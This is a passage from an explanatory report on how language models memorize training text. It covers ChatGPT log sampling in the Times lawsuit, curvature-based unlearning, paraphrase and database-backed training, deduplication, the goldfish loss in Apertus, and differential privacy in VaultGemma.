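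The sample of 20 million logs is also small compared with ChatGPT's total use. Judge Ona Wang, who ordered OpenAI to hand over the logs, noted that the company keeps "tens of billions" of them, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Ordered to Hand Over 20M ChatGPT Logs*. At the sample's rate, 20 billion conversations would contain about 24,000 verbatim copies.

Most of those conversations have nothing to do with news, so they give ChatGPT no occasion to reproduce Times articles. If users asked for the text of a specific article in, say, one conversation in 10,000, the sample would contain 2,000 such requests, and 24 copies would be a rate of 1.2%. OpenAI's figure is appropriate for estimating how many copies reach the public, but not for estimating what happens when a reader asks for an article.

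How often ChatGPT reproduces training text depends on its safeguards as well as on what the model has memorized. The safeguards are meant to prevent it from reproducing long passages, so a low rate may mean that the weights contain little memorized text or that the safeguards usually work. A count of verbatim copies also leaves out near-copies, which were far more common than exact ones in Google's tests.

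We also can't infer much about a particular writer from the total. If none of the 24 copies came from her work, the true rate for her could still be as high as three in 20 million conversations, which would be 3,000 copies across 20 billion conversations.

The court has not decided how much weight to give these numbers. On 6 November, Judge Sidney Stein accepted 56 briefs from outsiders on the case, according to *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026). In one of them, *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, Sag (2026) supports neither side and argues that courts should judge a model by its outputs under realistic conditions. On that view, the conversation logs would matter more than any laboratory test.

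### What would settle the dispute over rates

News articles suit a matched comparison unusually well, because a newspaper keeps publishing after a model's training ends, often with the same reporters and on the same subjects. A neutral expert with access to OpenAI's weights could compare the probabilities of the articles in the lawsuit with those of later articles and report the result for each one. The expert would have to exclude later articles that quote earlier ones. The comparison would need only modest computing time. The whole study of 200 books, with more than 3,000 experiments, took the equivalent of 394 days on one graphics processor, and many processors can share the work.

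Both sides could use the logs to settle how often memorized text reaches users, if they agreed on the sampling. A random sample is good for estimating the overall rate but contains few requests for news, so an expert could add a second sample of conversations that mention a publisher or one of its articles, and report the two rates separately. She would have to count near-copies as well as exact ones, and exclude text that ChatGPT had just fetched from the web or that the user had pasted in. She would also need to estimate how many relevant conversations users had deleted.

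Both tests would need repeating for new models, since Google's and Meta's figures have changed considerably from one generation to the next.

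## Can knowledge be kept without the wording?

A developer could avoid much of the copyright dispute by training a model that can describe a novel's plot but can't recite its text. This is possible if the model stores facts separately from the sentences it learned them from, because the developer can then remove the sentences and keep the facts. Otherwise, removing memorized text also removes knowledge.

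It looks possible for a model to keep well-known facts without keeping their wording. The fact that Astana is the capital of Kazakhstan appears on thousands of pages, in many different wordings. Memorizing one of those sentences does little to help a model predict the others, but knowing the fact helps with all of them. A paragraph of a novel has only one wording, however many copies are on the web, so training on it rewards memorizing the exact words.

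Rare facts are harder to separate from their wording. Suppose the surgeon's acquittal appeared in a single article in a local newspaper. The model sees the verdict only in the journalist's phrasing, and may store it only as part of a memorized string. Removing the string would then remove the verdict. Feldman argues that memorization is most useful for rare cases like this.

Separating facts from wording would not protect the woman hiding from her former partner, because her address is just as dangerous however it is worded. A developer would have to be able to remove that particular fact.

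### Removing what few texts use

In 2025 Jack Merullo and colleagues at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, tried to remove memorized text from finished models. Their method uses the loss, a number that measures how badly a model predicts text. A small change to the weights can be a step in any of a huge number of directions, each of which raises some weights and lowers others in fixed proportions. Near the end of training, a step in most directions makes the loss worse, and the curvature of a direction measures how much worse:

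increase in loss ≈ ½ × curvature × (size of step)²

For one memorized passage, the loss curves sharply along the directions in the model's weights that store it, because even a small change along them disrupts the model's recitation. In Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, Merullo's team averaged the curvature over many passages, which reverses the pattern. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 1,000 for a single passage in a million and zero for the rest, so its average is 0.001. A direction that helps with grammar might have a curvature of 1 for every passage, so its average is 1. Merullo's team explains that directions with low average curvature therefore tend to hold memorized text and other rarely used material.

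The edit has four steps:

1. Run the model on a random sample of its training text, and record the signals that enter each chosen layer and the corrections that training would send back.
2. Use these records to estimate the curvature. An exact calculation would be far too large, so the team used a standard approximation called K-FAC.
3. Rewrite each chosen block of weights as a sum of components, ranked by curvature.
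4. Set the components with the lowest curvature to zero.

In the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, the team edited two blocks of weights in each of three layers and kept the components that made up 60% of the total curvature. The method doesn't need a list of passages to forget, although the team used some memorized passages to choose which layers to edit and how strongly.

| Test | Original model | Edited model |
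|---|---|---|
| Memorized web passages, recited exactly | 99.9% | 3.4% |
| Historical quotations, last eight tokens exact | 99.9% | 16.1% |
| TriviaQA, general-knowledge questions answered from memory | 78.0% | 64.8% |
| TriviaQA, with a relevant page in the prompt | 76.0% | 72.0% |
| OpenBookQA, science questions with a relevant fact in the prompt | 88.8% | 89.4% |
| GSM8K, school mathematics problems | 67.5% | 44.7% |
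| BIG-Bench Hard, 27 tasks that mostly test reasoning | 49.9% | 47.5% |

The original model scored almost 100% on the first two tests because the team had selected text the model could already recite. After the edit, the model recited almost none of that text but kept about five-sixths of its score on general-knowledge questions. Its score on evaluating logical expressions rose from 76.4% to 81.2%.

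The losses were concentrated among rare facts, however. When the team tested 26 kinds of factual relation, accuracy on common ones, such as a country's largest city, hardly changed. For companies and their chief executives, one of the rarest, it fell by 78%. We would expect this if models store rare facts in much the same way as passages, which would make it hard to remove memorized passages without losing rare facts too.

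The edit harmed arithmetic even more than general knowledge. In one problem about sheep, the edited model followed the same steps as the original and correctly found flocks of 20, 80 and 160, but added them up to 220 instead of 260. Merullo's team doesn't know whether the original model had memorized such sums or calculated them with precise but rarely used components.

The edit also doesn't distinguish text a developer wants to keep from text she wants to remove. The edited model could still continue the preamble to the US Constitution. But when given "Double, double toil and trouble" from *Macbeth*, it repeated "toil and trouble", while the original model continued with the next line. A student who asked the edited model for a Shakespeare sonnet would probably not get an accurate one.

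### How well the separation holds up

Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, tested the same idea on small networks, using exact curvature calculations for each layer. They added 500 images of random noise, with random labels, to an image classifier's training data, and the classifier memorized them. Keeping only the 45 or so most curved directions in its first layer preserved nearly all its accuracy on real photographs but reduced its accuracy on the noise images to below 30%. The same edit in the last layer didn't separate accuracy on the photographs from accuracy on the noise at all.

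In another experiment, Bernstein and colleagues gave 10% of the training images wrong labels. When they estimated curvature across the whole network, they could separate the memorized errors from real learning only if they used correctly labelled images alone. A language model's developer doesn't have an equivalent clean collection, because building one would require knowing which documents the model had memorized. Bernstein and colleagues also emphasize that the method can't remove one chosen item.

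Low-curvature directions can also hold useful skills. *CurvDelta* (2026) introduces a training method that changes a model only in such directions, so that the model can learn new things without losing old ones. Its experiments included mathematical reasoning and writing code. A developer who later cleared those directions to remove memorized text might remove the new skills as well.

In 2024, Jing Huang, Diyi Yang and Christopher Potts of Stanford University raised the broader objection that it would be very hard to suppress verbatim memorization without making a model worse. They inserted chosen sequences into the training data of existing models and studied how the models recited them. Recitation depended heavily on the general ability to predict text, and better-trained models memorized new sequences more easily.

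Merullo's results only partly support this. The edited model did become worse at predicting ordinary text, with its perplexity (a measure of uncertainty about the next token) rising from 19.0 to 22.8, but its reasoning suffered little. The edit also disrupted recitation substantially, since restoring the original web passages would have required changing about 70% of their tokens on average. Recitation may depend on general language ability but still be separable from it.

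### Teaching a fact in many wordings

A developer can also try to prevent the problem by varying the wording in the training data. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained models on biographies of invented people. When each biography had only one wording, a model could learn to recite the text without gaining usable knowledge, and still fail most questions about the person. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026) report in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* that adding paraphrases raised factual recall from 9.7% to 96.6%.

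*FictionalQA* reports that models very often learn facts without memorizing any of the documents that contain them. Davidson and colleagues taught models 150 invented facts, using ten paraphrases of each, and the models could then answer questions in forms they had never seen in training. After further training on unrelated facts, the models stayed much better at recognizing correct answers than at producing them. A model might correctly answer "Was the surgeon acquitted?" but fail to give the verdict when asked how the case ended.

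Unlike Allen-Zhu and Li, Hoyeon Chang and colleagues reported in 2024 that paraphrases made models learn facts less well. Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to batch size, the number of text samples a model processes before each adjustment to its weights. In their own tests with small batches, repeating the exact text helped for about 20 exposures and then made the model sharply worse, while nine paraphrases kept it improving for about 40. Large batches mix in more unrelated text, which also prevents the decline, so paraphrasing adds little. Chang's batches were more than 20 times as large as Allen-Zhu and Li's.

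Rewriting the material in new forms helped more. Lee and colleagues collected 36 scientific papers, court opinions and medical case reports that postdate OLMo 2's training data. They had a language model rewrite each one as a textbook chapter, a blog post, and a set of questions and answers. They then resumed pretraining OLMo 2 7B for 100 steps on different mixtures of these texts, each with the same number of relevant tokens.

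| New training text | Multiple-choice questions on stated facts | Multiple-choice questions requiring inference | Average log-probability of the original phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3% | 41.3% | −16.30 |
| Exact copies | 37.2% | 42.1% | −10.00 |
| Original and nine paraphrases | 37.5% | 41.7% | −10.33 |
| Original, paraphrases and new forms | 40.3% | 49.2% | −9.56 |
| New forms only | 42.3% | 50.9% | −11.99 |

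The last column comes from a test in which the model had to finish a sentence with a phrase from the original document, and values closer to zero mean a higher probability. The model trained only on the new forms assigned the original phrase about a seventh of the probability, on average, that the model trained on exact copies did, yet it answered more questions correctly. This is close to what a developer would want when training on a novel or a newspaper article, because the model retains more of the content and less of the wording.

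But the phrases were short, and the model still gave them a much higher probability than it had before reading anything on the subject. The experiment didn't measure whether the model could recite a whole passage. The gain on factual questions was only about five percentage points over exact copies, and a 1-billion-parameter model gained little from the new forms. However, the method doesn't require an expensive model to do the rewriting. Lee and colleagues tried eleven configurations of various models, and the rewriting model's capability hardly affected the results.

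Another method, *ParaPO* (2025), uses rewording to correct a model that has already memorized a passage. The developer uses a prefix test to find passages the model can recite, then pairs each with a paraphrase. Further training raises the probability of the paraphrase relative to the original. Because the paraphrase and the original mean the same thing, this training should mostly affect the wording. The method is nearly the reverse of Quote-Tuning, which rewarded models for quoting Wikipedia.

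Rewording would ruin a statute or a software licence, so a developer would have to exempt texts whose exact words matter. It would also leave the woman's address in the weights, perhaps more firmly than before.

### Keeping facts in a database

Some researchers would rather take specific facts out of the weights altogether. *KARLA* (2026), which connects a language model to the user's existing database, cites theoretical work suggesting that looking facts up works better than memorizing them when a model's storage is limited.

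Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, designed a model for this purpose, a type that later work calls a limited-memory language model. In their example, a sentence says that Napoleon was born on 15 August 1769 in Ajaccio to Letizia Bonaparte. The model should learn the general knowledge that people have mothers and are born somewhere on some date, while Napoleon's birth date, birthplace and mother's name belong in an external database.

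To prepare the training data, GPT-4o marked the facts in 1,000 documents, and a smaller model learned from these examples to mark the rest of a Wikipedia collection. Each fact became a database entry with a subject, a relation and a value, such as "Napoleon", "birthplace" and "Ajaccio". Software also inserted a lookup request and its result into the text before each fact.

During training, the loss leaves out the values that the lookups return:

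loss = − sum of log P(token | earlier tokens), over all tokens except those in the returned values

The model's input includes "Ajaccio", but training rewards the model for requesting the birthplace at the right moment and for using the answer, not for predicting it. When the trained model writes such a request, generation pauses while software finds the closest entry in the database and inserts its value.

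Zhao and colleagues tested how accurately a model with 382 million parameters wrote short biographies. A trusted source supported 31.9% of its claims, compared with 14.0% for an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same articles. Llama 2 7B, about 18 times larger, reached 34.0%.

In *Co-LMLM*, Yair Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made the lookups more flexible. (A different Feldman proved the theorem about rare examples.) The database holds short pieces of text instead of three-part entries, and the model searches it using internal signals, without writing a query. The table compares two 360-million-parameter models trained on the same 90 billion tokens of web text.

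| Test | Ordinary model | Co-LMLM | Co-LMLM with the database off |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, general knowledge | 18.6% | 36.9% | 9.2% |
| PopQA, less well-known subjects | 18.9% | 50.6% | 17.3% |
| SimpleQA Verified, difficult factual questions | 1.3% | 21.7% | 0.5% |
| T-REx, completing factual statements | 50.5% | 54.5% | 33.3% |
| Supported claims in biographies | 11.9% | 33.3% | 16.2% |

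On SimpleQA Verified, the small model beat the leaderboard score of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a far larger model. The two models in the table both averaged about 55% on tests of language understanding, so moving facts out of the weights didn't damage general ability, at least on these tests.

The last column is evidence that many facts were no longer stored in the weights. Some remained, since the model still completed a third of the T-REx statements without the database. Some of those statements are easy to guess, such as one describing a man born in 1968 as an Indian ___, where the answer is "actor". But Zhao and colleagues also acknowledge that their method leaves some factual knowledge in the model.

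### Deleting a database entry

Once a fact is in the database, the developer can correct it in one place, which would have helped when Kazakhstan's capital changed its name. Deleting a fact is just as simple. Zhao and colleagues tested deletion with TOFU, a set of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They deleted the entries for 5% of the data and compared the edited model with one that had never seen those authors. A statistical test showed no significant difference between the two on questions about the authors, and the edited model did as well as before on everything else. A leading method that deletes facts by changing the model's weights made the model worse overall. Feldman and colleagues got similar results with Co-LMLM.

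This would help the woman hiding from her former partner more than any method that removes only wording. But her case would be more complicated than the test. Her address might be in several of the roughly 2.2 billion entries in Co-LMLM's largest database, which come from ordinary text. If the marking software had missed even one mention, the model would have trained on the address in the usual way, and deleting entries would not remove it from the weights.

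The method also doesn't stop a model from memorizing wording, because the loss leaves out only the marked facts and the model still learns to predict the prose around them. If the web had hundreds of copies of a novel's chapter, a limited-memory model could memorize most of the chapter without its names and dates, and then fill those in from its database.

### When a lookup fails

A model that relies on lookups can give a wrong answer even if the right one is in its database. Feldman and colleagues checked 100 of Co-LMLM's answers to PopQA questions and found 45 errors. In 32 of these, the lookup returned the wrong information. In 12, the model didn't look up what it needed. In the remaining one, it found the right fact but didn't use it.

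Some of the questions were ambiguous. One asked who wrote *Rage*, a title shared by at least five books, and the lookup found the wrong author. Another asked who directed a film called *The Photo*, and the lookup returned a cinematographer and a photography magazine. Forcing the model to search before every answer corrected 101 answers on the full test but made 63 right answers wrong.

An ordinary model with a search tool can be more accurate than Co-LMLM on some tests. When Feldman and colleagues gave their ordinary model four Wikipedia passages with each question, it overtook Co-LMLM on TriviaQA (42.5% to 36.9%) and T-REx (86.4% to 54.5%). Co-LMLM stayed ahead on PopQA and SimpleQA Verified, and giving it the passages too improved its results on all four tests. Accuracy alone is therefore a weak reason to train a model this way. The better reason is control over what the weights contain,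 because adding a search tool to an ordinary model doesn't remove what it memorized in training.

### Memory that can be detached

Other designs keep facts in weights but put those weights in a separate store. Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues at Apple built such a system in *Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (2025). They sorted 3.2 billion web documents by topic into 16 groups, split each group into 16 smaller ones, and repeated the split twice more. They then gave the groups their own blocks of weights. For each question, the system picks the closest groups and attaches their blocks to a small main model, adding about 10% to its size.

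During training, each document changes the main model and only the memory blocks for its topic, so blocks for narrow topics are less likely to lose rare facts when the model trains on unrelated text. A model with 1.4 billion parameters scored 54.9% on tests of specific knowledge with the right blocks attached and 51.3% with a general-purpose block of the same size. The effect was largest for rare facts. When asked for the atomic numbers of the elements that appeared least often in its training data, the model was right 17% of the time without memory and 83% with it.

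Detaching memory removes knowledge, but imprecisely. When Pouransari and colleagues blocked the best-matching sixteenth of the memory for a 410-million-parameter model, its accuracy on atomic numbers fell from 70% to 20%. The smallest blocks in that model each cover about 780,000 documents on average, so they are too large for deleting only one person's address. But a developer could leave out a whole collection, such as a hospital's records, and attach it only for the hospital's staff.

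The survey *Memory for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related design called Engram, in which the model looks up stored values as it processes text. Feldman and colleagues object that people can't directly read or edit this kind of memory the way they can a database of text. Another design, memorization sinks, reserves part of the network for memorized text so that the developer can discard that part after training.

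### The "cognitive core"

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, thinks models might be better if they knew less. In an October 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he argued that AI agents cope badly with situations unlike anything on the internet, perhaps partly because they have memorized too much. Goodfire quotes him as saying that researchers should remove some of the knowledge and keep "what I call this cognitive core". In a remark reproduced in *andrej karpathy on llm cognitive deficits*, he describes this core as a model with a few billion parameters that "maximally sacrifices encyclopedic knowledge for capability".

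Others doubt that knowledge is a handicap. A commenter on the blog thezvi quotes the objection "I don't buy that knowledge tends to get in the way" and replies that Karpathy may have meant that memorizing gets in the way of learning. That narrower claim has some support. Bernstein and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, on a limited set of tasks. At first it got better at new tasks, but it got worse as it memorized the ones it was trained on. Removing low-curvature directions from one of its layers recovered about half the lost ability.

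In larger models, the evidence for a separate core is mixed. Merullo's edited model kept most of its reasoning, as Karpathy would hope, but its score on school mathematics fell by a third. An agent with that weakness would need a calculator to add up a budget. Lee and colleagues found that models learned new documents better when they also trained on background material. Training on the same number of tokens of paraphrases helped at least as much, but the result gives no sign that prior knowledge interferes with learning.

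A core that looks up every fact would also need a way to choose what to look up. If a patient has a rash, joint pain and a recent tick bite, a doctor who remembers Lyme disease will think of it at once, but a model with no medical facts in its weights may not search for it. Similarly, in the study of German legal opinions, giving models the text of the relevant provisions closed only a small part of the gap between weak and strong models. Zhao and colleagues say that questions requiring several connected facts are outside their method's current scope, and that complex reasoning remains an open problem for it.

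This objection is strongest for facts that connect to many others, such as the symptoms of a disease. It is weak for a birthday or a home address, which a model almost never needs in order to work out anything else. A developer could therefore keep medical knowledge in the weights and put personal details in a database, or leave them out altogether.

### An experiment that could settle the question

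The existing experiments test different parts of the problem on different models. Merullo's team measured recitation and factual recall, but didn't control how often each fact had appeared or in how many wordings. Lee and colleagues controlled the wording but didn't test recitation of whole passages. The limited-memory studies used small models and mostly simple questions.

A better experiment would use several thousand facts, invented so that no model could have learned them elsewhere, and put each in its own document. Researchers would train otherwise identical models on either exact copies of the documents or rewritten versions without the originals, keeping the number of relevant tokens the same. They would apply the curvature edit to some of the models trained on exact copies, and would also train limited-memory models with the facts in a database. Every version would need models of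 several sizes, up to at least tens of billions of parameters, and the number of copies should range from one to about a thousand.

The researchers would then test all the models for recitation, using a matched comparison, and for factual recall, using open-ended questions in new wording. They would also set problems that require two or three of the facts without naming them, like the one about the patient with the tick bite.

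If the models trained on rewritten documents learned as many facts as those trained on exact copies, but reproduced the originals no better than unseen text, developers could keep knowledge without the wording wherever rewriting is practical. Where it isn't, they could try using the curvature edit to remove memorized text from a finished model. If the edit also removed rare facts, even when the training data had included many copies, developers would have to accept losing some of the model's knowledge. If the limited-memory models answered simple questions well but failed the combined problems, that would be good evidence that a model needs some facts in its weights to reason with them.

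## What suppression during training achieves and costs

The limited-memory models keep chosen facts out of their weights, but they are small, and developers train nearly all large models in the usual way. A developer who wants such a model to memorize less can clean the data, leave some tokens out of the loss, or add noise to the weight updates. Researchers have also tried to collect memorized text in one part of the network so that they can delete it later. These methods differ in which texts they affect and how much they reduce the model's abilities. Ideally, the model would memorize the software licence and the drug dose but not the woman's address or the novel's chapter.

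### Removing repeated copies

Models memorize repeated text most easily, so developers usually start with deduplication, which means removing repeated text from the training data. In 2022, Katherine Lee, Daphne Ippolito and colleagues published two tools for this. One finds every stretch of at least 50 tokens that occurs more than once, and the other finds documents that share most of their phrases. In C4, a widely used collection of web pages, they found a 61-word sentence that occurred more than 60,000 times. Models trained on the deduplicated data produced memorized text about a tenth as often and needed fewer training steps to reach the same accuracy.

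Removing a few copies of a passage from the training data can make a model much less likely to generate it. Nikhil Kandpal, Eric Wallace and Colin Raffel reported in the same year that models generated a passage that appeared ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that appeared once.

Deduplication works less well on near-copies. Fans may post a chapter of a novel with different spelling, missing paragraphs or new line breaks. Igor Shilov, Matthieu Meeus and Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye found that an altered copy can contribute up to 80% as much to memorization as an exact one, and that many altered copies survive deduplication. Looser matching would remove more of them, but also documents that merely share a template, such as contracts.

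Meta says it removed duplicate documents and frequently repeated lines from Llama 3's web data, yet Llama 3.1 70B memorized nearly all of the first Harry Potter book. Meta has not published the data, so outsiders can't tell whether near-copies survived the cleaning or whether the model trained on one copy of the book several times.

Deduplication also leaves one copy of everything. The running club posted its members' addresses only once, so deduplication does not protect the woman hiding from her former partner. One copy may be enough for a very large model to memorize. *Democratizing AI* (Singh, Singhania and colleagues, 2025) describes models that can memorize training data in a single pass, which it calls "catastrophic memorization".

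The method does harm when the repetition was useful. Developers often repeat their best sources on purpose. Google, for example, sampled some documents up to seven times for VaultGemma, a small model discussed below. Strict deduplication would also reduce the many copies of the MIT licence to one, making it harder for a model to give the programmer the exact text. A developer could avoid this by exempting licences.

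### Planting text to measure frequency and timing

It is hard to tell from a finished model whether it memorized a passage because the passage appeared often in the training data or because it was simple. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) separated these explanations in *Hubble* by inserting text into the training data of their own models and choosing at random how often each item appeared.

The researchers planted biographies, court cases, chat logs, benchmark questions, and passages from books and Wikipedia in the training data. Each item appeared 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. To keep these counts accurate, they first removed 7,540 documents that matched the planted texts. They then trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens, and trained a twin of each model without the planted text. The planted text made up 0.08% of the 100-billion-token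 collection, and the models trained with it did as well as their twins on general tests.

Memorization depended on how common a text was relative to the rest of the training data. When texts were repeated the same number of times, the 8-billion-parameter model memorized less of nearly every kind of text after training on 500 billion tokens than after training on 100 billion. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend diluting sensitive data by training on more text. This takes more computing, but developers often train on more text anyway to get a better model.

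Dilution helps only if the added data contains few new copies of the text that the model should not memorize. It should work for an address that appeared on one web page, but it may do little for a famous novel, because a collection with five times as many web pages may also contain five times as many excerpts. Larger models also memorized texts that had fewer copies, so a developer who enlarges the model and the dataset together may gain little.

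Wei and colleagues studied timing by training six 1-billion-parameter models in which the planted text appeared only during one half or one quarter of training. When the text appeared only in the first quarter, the finished model showed no memorization of it on their tests. When it appeared only in the last quarter, the model memorized more than when the same copies were spread over the whole run.

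A developer could use this result without identifying every sensitive document, by training on web forums early and on statutes and software licences late. But developers commonly save their highest-quality sources for the end, and those may include books whose authors object to memorization. The experiments on test questions described earlier also showed that an advantage from early exposure can return after further training, so text that seems forgotten may still influence the model.

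The planted biographies show how much the result of a privacy test depends on what the person asking already knows. Each biography listed details such as a birthplace, university, birthday and email address. When the researchers supplied most of a biography, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens could identify the missing detail almost every time if the training data contained 16 copies. It did much worse when they supplied only the name. A former partner who already knows a great deal about the woman is therefore more likely than a stranger to get her address from the model.

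Removing exact copies doesn't solve this problem, because a fact can appear in many wordings. When Wei and colleagues trained a model on paraphrased biographies, it still revealed the details. With many repetitions, the 8-billion-parameter version was better at answering from the name alone than a model trained on exact copies. Paraphrasing may therefore make a person's address easier to obtain.

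### Leaving tokens out of the loss

Abhimanyu Hans and colleagues introduced the goldfish loss in 2024 to stop models from learning long passages whole. Like the limited-memory models, it leaves some tokens out of the loss, but it selects them without regard to meaning. For each token, the training software does the following:

1. It takes the h tokens that come before.
2. It turns them into a number between 0 and 1 with a hash function, a calculation that always gives the same result for the same input but is otherwise close to random.
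3. If the number is below 1/k, it leaves the current token out of the loss.

The model still reads that token as part of the context for later ones, but training never rewards it for predicting the token.

The hash makes the software drop the same tokens from every exact copy of a passage. If the software dropped tokens at random each time, a model that saw the passage 100 times would eventually train on every token.

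Hans and colleagues tested the method by training a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for 100 passes over 100 Wikipedia articles. The model memorized 84 of the articles word for word with the ordinary loss, and none when one token in four was left out of the loss.

The largest models known to have used the goldfish loss from the start of pretraining are the Apertus models, which EPFL, ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released in 2025. They have 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, used k = 50 and h = 50. In a passage of 500 tokens, the model therefore never trains on

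500 ÷ 50 = 10 tokens

on average. (At the start of a document the average is about nine, because the first 49 tokens don't have enough text before them to hash.) Suppose the model knows the other 490 tokens perfectly and has an even chance of guessing each missing one. It will then get all ten right about once in 1,000 tries. If the most probable guess is wrong at any gap, even greedy decoding fails to reproduce the passage exactly, which is what the publisher of an open-weight model needs.

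Short texts get much less protection. Each token has a 98% chance of staying in the loss, so a 50-token passage has a 36% chance of keeping every token, and a ten-token address has an 82% chance. The goldfish loss is therefore a reasonable method for novels but a poor one for addresses. Apertus's developers separately filtered personal details out of the data.

### The evidence from Apertus

Before the main training run, the Apertus team trained Llama-style models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on 83 billion tokens, once with the ordinary loss and once with the goldfish loss. The data included passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright books, repeated different numbers of times. The team measured copying with Rouge-L, a score based on the longest series of tokens that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. The goldfish loss kept the score low at all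 three sizes, although it rose slightly for the 8-billion-parameter model on the most repeated passages.

Suppression appeared to do little harm to performance. The 1-billion-parameter goldfish model did somewhat worse than its twin on some tests, such as a set of difficult science questions (32.3% against 35.2%). The 8-billion-parameter one did better than its twin on nearly all of them, and its perplexity on Wikipedia text was also lower (12.4 against 13.2). But these tests are a poor measure of whether a model has learned rare facts. On MMLU, the broadest test of knowledge in the comparison, both 8-billion-parameter models scored about 25 to 27%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among the four options, so the test could not have revealed a loss of knowledge.

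The full Apertus models were trained on 15 trillion tokens, including Gutenberg passages repeated up to 128 times. Hernández-Cano and colleagues gave the finished models between 50 and 5,000 tokens of a passage and compared the next 500 tokens they generated with the original. Passages the models had never seen had a similarity score of about 0.18, because any two English texts share many common words. When the 70-billion-parameter model was given 500 tokens of context, passages it had seen 128 times scored only 0.188. The longest unbroken copied stretch averaged six or seven tokens.

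Under greedy decoding, the model often repeated itself, which could have lowered the score even if the model had forgotten nothing. When the test was repeated with random sampling, the text was as varied as ordinary prose, but the scores stayed just as low.

This result is weaker evidence for the goldfish loss than it looks, because nobody trained a 70-billion-parameter Apertus with the ordinary loss for comparison. The Gutenberg passages were also diluted, since the full run contained about 180 times as much text as the 83-billion-token experiments, and the Hubble models showed that dilution alone reduces memorization. The smaller controlled experiments are better evidence that the goldfish loss itself works.

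The Apertus results also hint at a different effect of timing than the Hubble results do. Among the most memorized passages, memorization was stronger for those that appeared in the first 9 trillion tokens than for those that appeared between 9 and 12 trillion. But the two sets contained different texts, and Hernández-Cano and colleagues warn that one set may have been easier to memorize.

### When copies have different gaps

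The goldfish loss failed to prevent memorization of passages from some famous works. Of 10,672 Gutenberg passages, 22 had an overlap score of at least 0.7, and all came from classics such as Keats's poems, Shakespeare's plays, the US Constitution and the Bible. These texts appear many times elsewhere on the web, often with different line breaks.

A single changed token changes the hash for the next 50 positions, after which the gaps line up again. A copy with one altered word in the middle would fill in only about one of the ten gaps in a 500-token passage. Different line breaks change far more of the gaps. The Gutenberg passages had a line break about every 21 tokens, so every window of 50 tokens contained at least two, and a web page with breaks in other places has an almost completely different set of gaps.

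With two such versions, a token stays untrained only if the software drops it from both:

(1 ÷ 50) × (1 ÷ 50) = 1 ÷ 2,500

A 500-token passage then has 0.2 untrained tokens on average, and about four in five passages have none. After a few more versions, almost no protection remains.

Few people will mind that Apertus can recite the Constitution, but popular modern novels may also be on the web in many formats, so the method may be weakest for the books most likely to lead to lawsuits. Developers could standardize spacing and line breaks before hashing, though this wouldn't help with changed words. They could also hash fewer preceding tokens, so that each change affects a shorter stretch of text. Hans and colleagues warn that the model might then never learn how some common phrases end, because training would always skip the token that follows the same few words.

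It isn't clear whether the developers have kept the method. They released a new version on 24 July 2026, according to Liip's *Apertus 1.5 first impressions from using Switzerland's updated AI model*. Swiss AI's *Apertus-v1.5-8B*, the model card for the smaller version, describes it as the original model with 4 trillion tokens of further pretraining. The card mentions "methods to prevent memorization of training data" but doesn't name them. If the developers went back to the ordinary loss and the same texts appeared again, the further training could fill in gaps that the first version had left.

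### Limiting the effect of any one example

The goldfish loss comes with no guarantee that a particular passage is safe. Differential privacy offers one by limiting the effect of each training example. Compare two training runs that differ in a single example. For any possible result, such as "the model reveals this phone number":

P(result, trained with the example) ≤ e^ε × P(result, trained without it) + δ

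The same limit applies when the two runs are swapped. Epsilon (ε) sets how far the probabilities may differ, and a smaller value means stronger privacy. Delta (δ) is a small allowance for cases where that limit fails.

Developers usually achieve this by changing how the model learns from each batch of examples. Normally, training calculates a correction to the weights for every example and applies the average. The private version first clips each correction, which means shrinking it if it exceeds a fixed size. It then adds random noise in proportion to that size:

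update = (sum of clipped corrections + noise) ÷ number of examples

Clipping limits how much an unusual example can affect the model, and the noise hides whether the example was in the training data. The amount of noise doesn't grow with the batch, so it matters less in a larger batch, which is why private training needs very large batches and a lot of computation.

Google pretrained VaultGemma, a model with 1 billion parameters, entirely with differential privacy. *VaultGemma* reports an ε of at most 2 and a δ of about one in 9 billion, with batches of roughly 518,000 sequences. Since e² is about 7.4, training on any one sequence can raise the probability of a result to at most about 7.4 times what it would otherwise be, plus δ. Suppose a sequence contains a random nine-digit number, like the canary in the experiments by Carlini and colleagues. Someone without the model has a one-in-a-billion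 chance of guessing it on the first try. With the model, that chance is at most about 7.5 in a billion, whatever method they use.

The guarantee protects a sequence of 1,024 tokens, not a person or a fact. If the woman's address appears in one sequence, the guarantee covers it. If it appears in seven, the limit for them together is e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million, which is so high that it gives almost no protection. The actual leak may still be small, because the formula describes the worst case. Google's team sampled some documents several times and counted each copy separately, so the guarantee for those documents is weaker too.

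Differential privacy therefore filters information by how often it appears. A model can learn the capital of Kazakhstan, because thousands of sequences mention it, but not an address that appeared once. This is close to what privacy requires. But a rare drug's correct dose may also appear only once, and differential privacy suppresses it just as strongly. If Feldman's argument is right, the model will lose accuracy on exactly such cases.

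VaultGemma's results fit both expectations. In the prefix test described earlier, Google found no exact or approximate memorization, although it found some in all its ordinary Gemma models. But VaultGemma answered only 11.2% of TriviaQA's general-knowledge questions correctly, against 39.8% for the ordinary Gemma 3 1B. On SIQA, a test of reasoning about social situations, the gap was much smaller (46.2% against 49.3%). Google describes VaultGemma as comparable to ordinary models from about five years earlier. Some of the gap may come from other improvements in Gemma 3, so these figures don't show how much privacy protection alone lowered the scores.

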